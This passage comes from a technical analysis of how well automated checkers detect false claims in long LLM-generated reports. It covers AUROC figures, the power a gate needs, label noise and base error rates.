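The single call became much worse at naming the right step on the longer traces, but no worse at identifying the types of error. A whole-response judge may therefore still be useful for detection when it can no longer locate errors. Nearly a quarter of the SWE-bench traces were too long for the single call, and the researchers left them out of its results.

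This is some of the best evidence that separate checks remain useful as the material gets longer. But the two sets differ in task as well as length, and localisation accuracy doesn't count errors a judge missed. By default, the system marks a run as failed if any step fails, so false alarms will accumulate in longer runs.

### How far measured accuracy is from what a gate needs

If a gate checks 100 claims per report and may hold back at most one in 20 reports that contain no false claims, it can flag only about one true claim in 2,000. The table shows my own calculations from the measured AUROCs, assuming exactly one of the 100 claims is false.

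| Checker | AUROC | Shift μ | Chance of flagging the false claim | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best resampling method, hardest case | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Best resampling method, easiest case | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2% | 7% |
| Best entity probe, long answers | 0.90 | 1.8 | 7% | 12% |
| Needed for 80% power | 0.998 | 4.1 | 79% | 80% |

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, less than a third of what the gate needs. The power is higher than the chance of flagging the false claim because a true claim sometimes triggers the alarm.

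The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false claims, and that claims are independent. It also assumes that the distribution of scores for true claims is known when the gate is set. The probe results can partly test the first assumption. For an AUROC of 0.90, the normal model predicts that a probe will catch about 72% of false entities at a 10% false-alarm rate, and the measured rate is 72%. For the linear probe and the two probes for the smaller Llama model, the predictions are within about three percentage points of the results on LongFact (own arithmetic).

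A false-alarm rate of 10% is 200 times the 0.05% that the gate can allow. At 0.05%, the normal model could underestimate the detection rate if some kinds of error, such as fabricated citations, stand out far more than others.

The model is probably too optimistic for entailment scores. A true claim can get the lowest possible score, zero, if none of the new versions mentions it. In the data from Bouchard and colleagues, the versions of a text contained 2.2 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims as a single version, so the average claim appeared in only about 31% to 45% of them (own arithmetic). Many true claims may therefore have scores near zero. If more than one in 2,000 true claims scores exactly zero, any threshold that flags the false claims with that score will make the false-alarm rate too high.

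### Labels, error rates and better models

Errors in the labels affect every AUROC above. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of claims, half of which Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked correct and half incorrect. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of them. If GPT-4o was right about every disagreement and Gemini's mistakes were unrelated to the scores, the true AUROC for the easiest case would be about 0.86 instead of 0.80, which would raise the shift only to about 1.5 (own arithmetic).

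Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. If the web-search labeller were only as accurate on real model outputs as it was on planted errors, a detector that perfectly separated false entities from true ones, without learning the labeller's mistakes, could score at most about 0.82 (own arithmetic). The best entity probe scored 0.90. Either the labeller is more accurate on real outputs, or the probe has learned some of its mistakes, such as treating obscure names as invented, or both.

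The error rates in these benchmarks are also far above those of the best current models. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, between 21% and 35% of claims were false, compared with the 0.8% that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.2 Thinking. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, but the share of flags that are correct does. If a detector catches 72% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, about 71% of its flags are correct when a quarter of claims are false, and about 5.5% are correct when 0.8% are false (own arithmetic).

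The AUROC may fall as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to detect. Obeso and colleagues ran probes from five models on the outputs of all five, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. They suggest that larger models may state correct facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned and therefore flags as fabricated.

None of the comparisons varied the length of one kind of text from a page to a long report. The texts from Bouchard and colleagues were shorter than a typical page. Their subjects had detailed Wikipedia articles, which probably makes both the writing and the checking easier than for an obscure drug.

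More data of the same kind wouldn't be enough to show whether a checker is ready for a long report. The comparison included 7,972 claims from Llama 4's biographies, and about 5,500 of them were marked correct. A checker with a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 should flag only about three of those 5,500. But when GPT-4o regraded claims that Gemini had marked correct, it rejected between 10% and 16% of them, depending on which model wrote the claims (own arithmetic). If even a tenth of those rejections were justified, at least 50 of the biography claims marked correct would be false, and a good checker would give many of them suspicious scores. The benchmark would count these correct detections as false alarms, and they could easily outnumber the three genuine false alarms.
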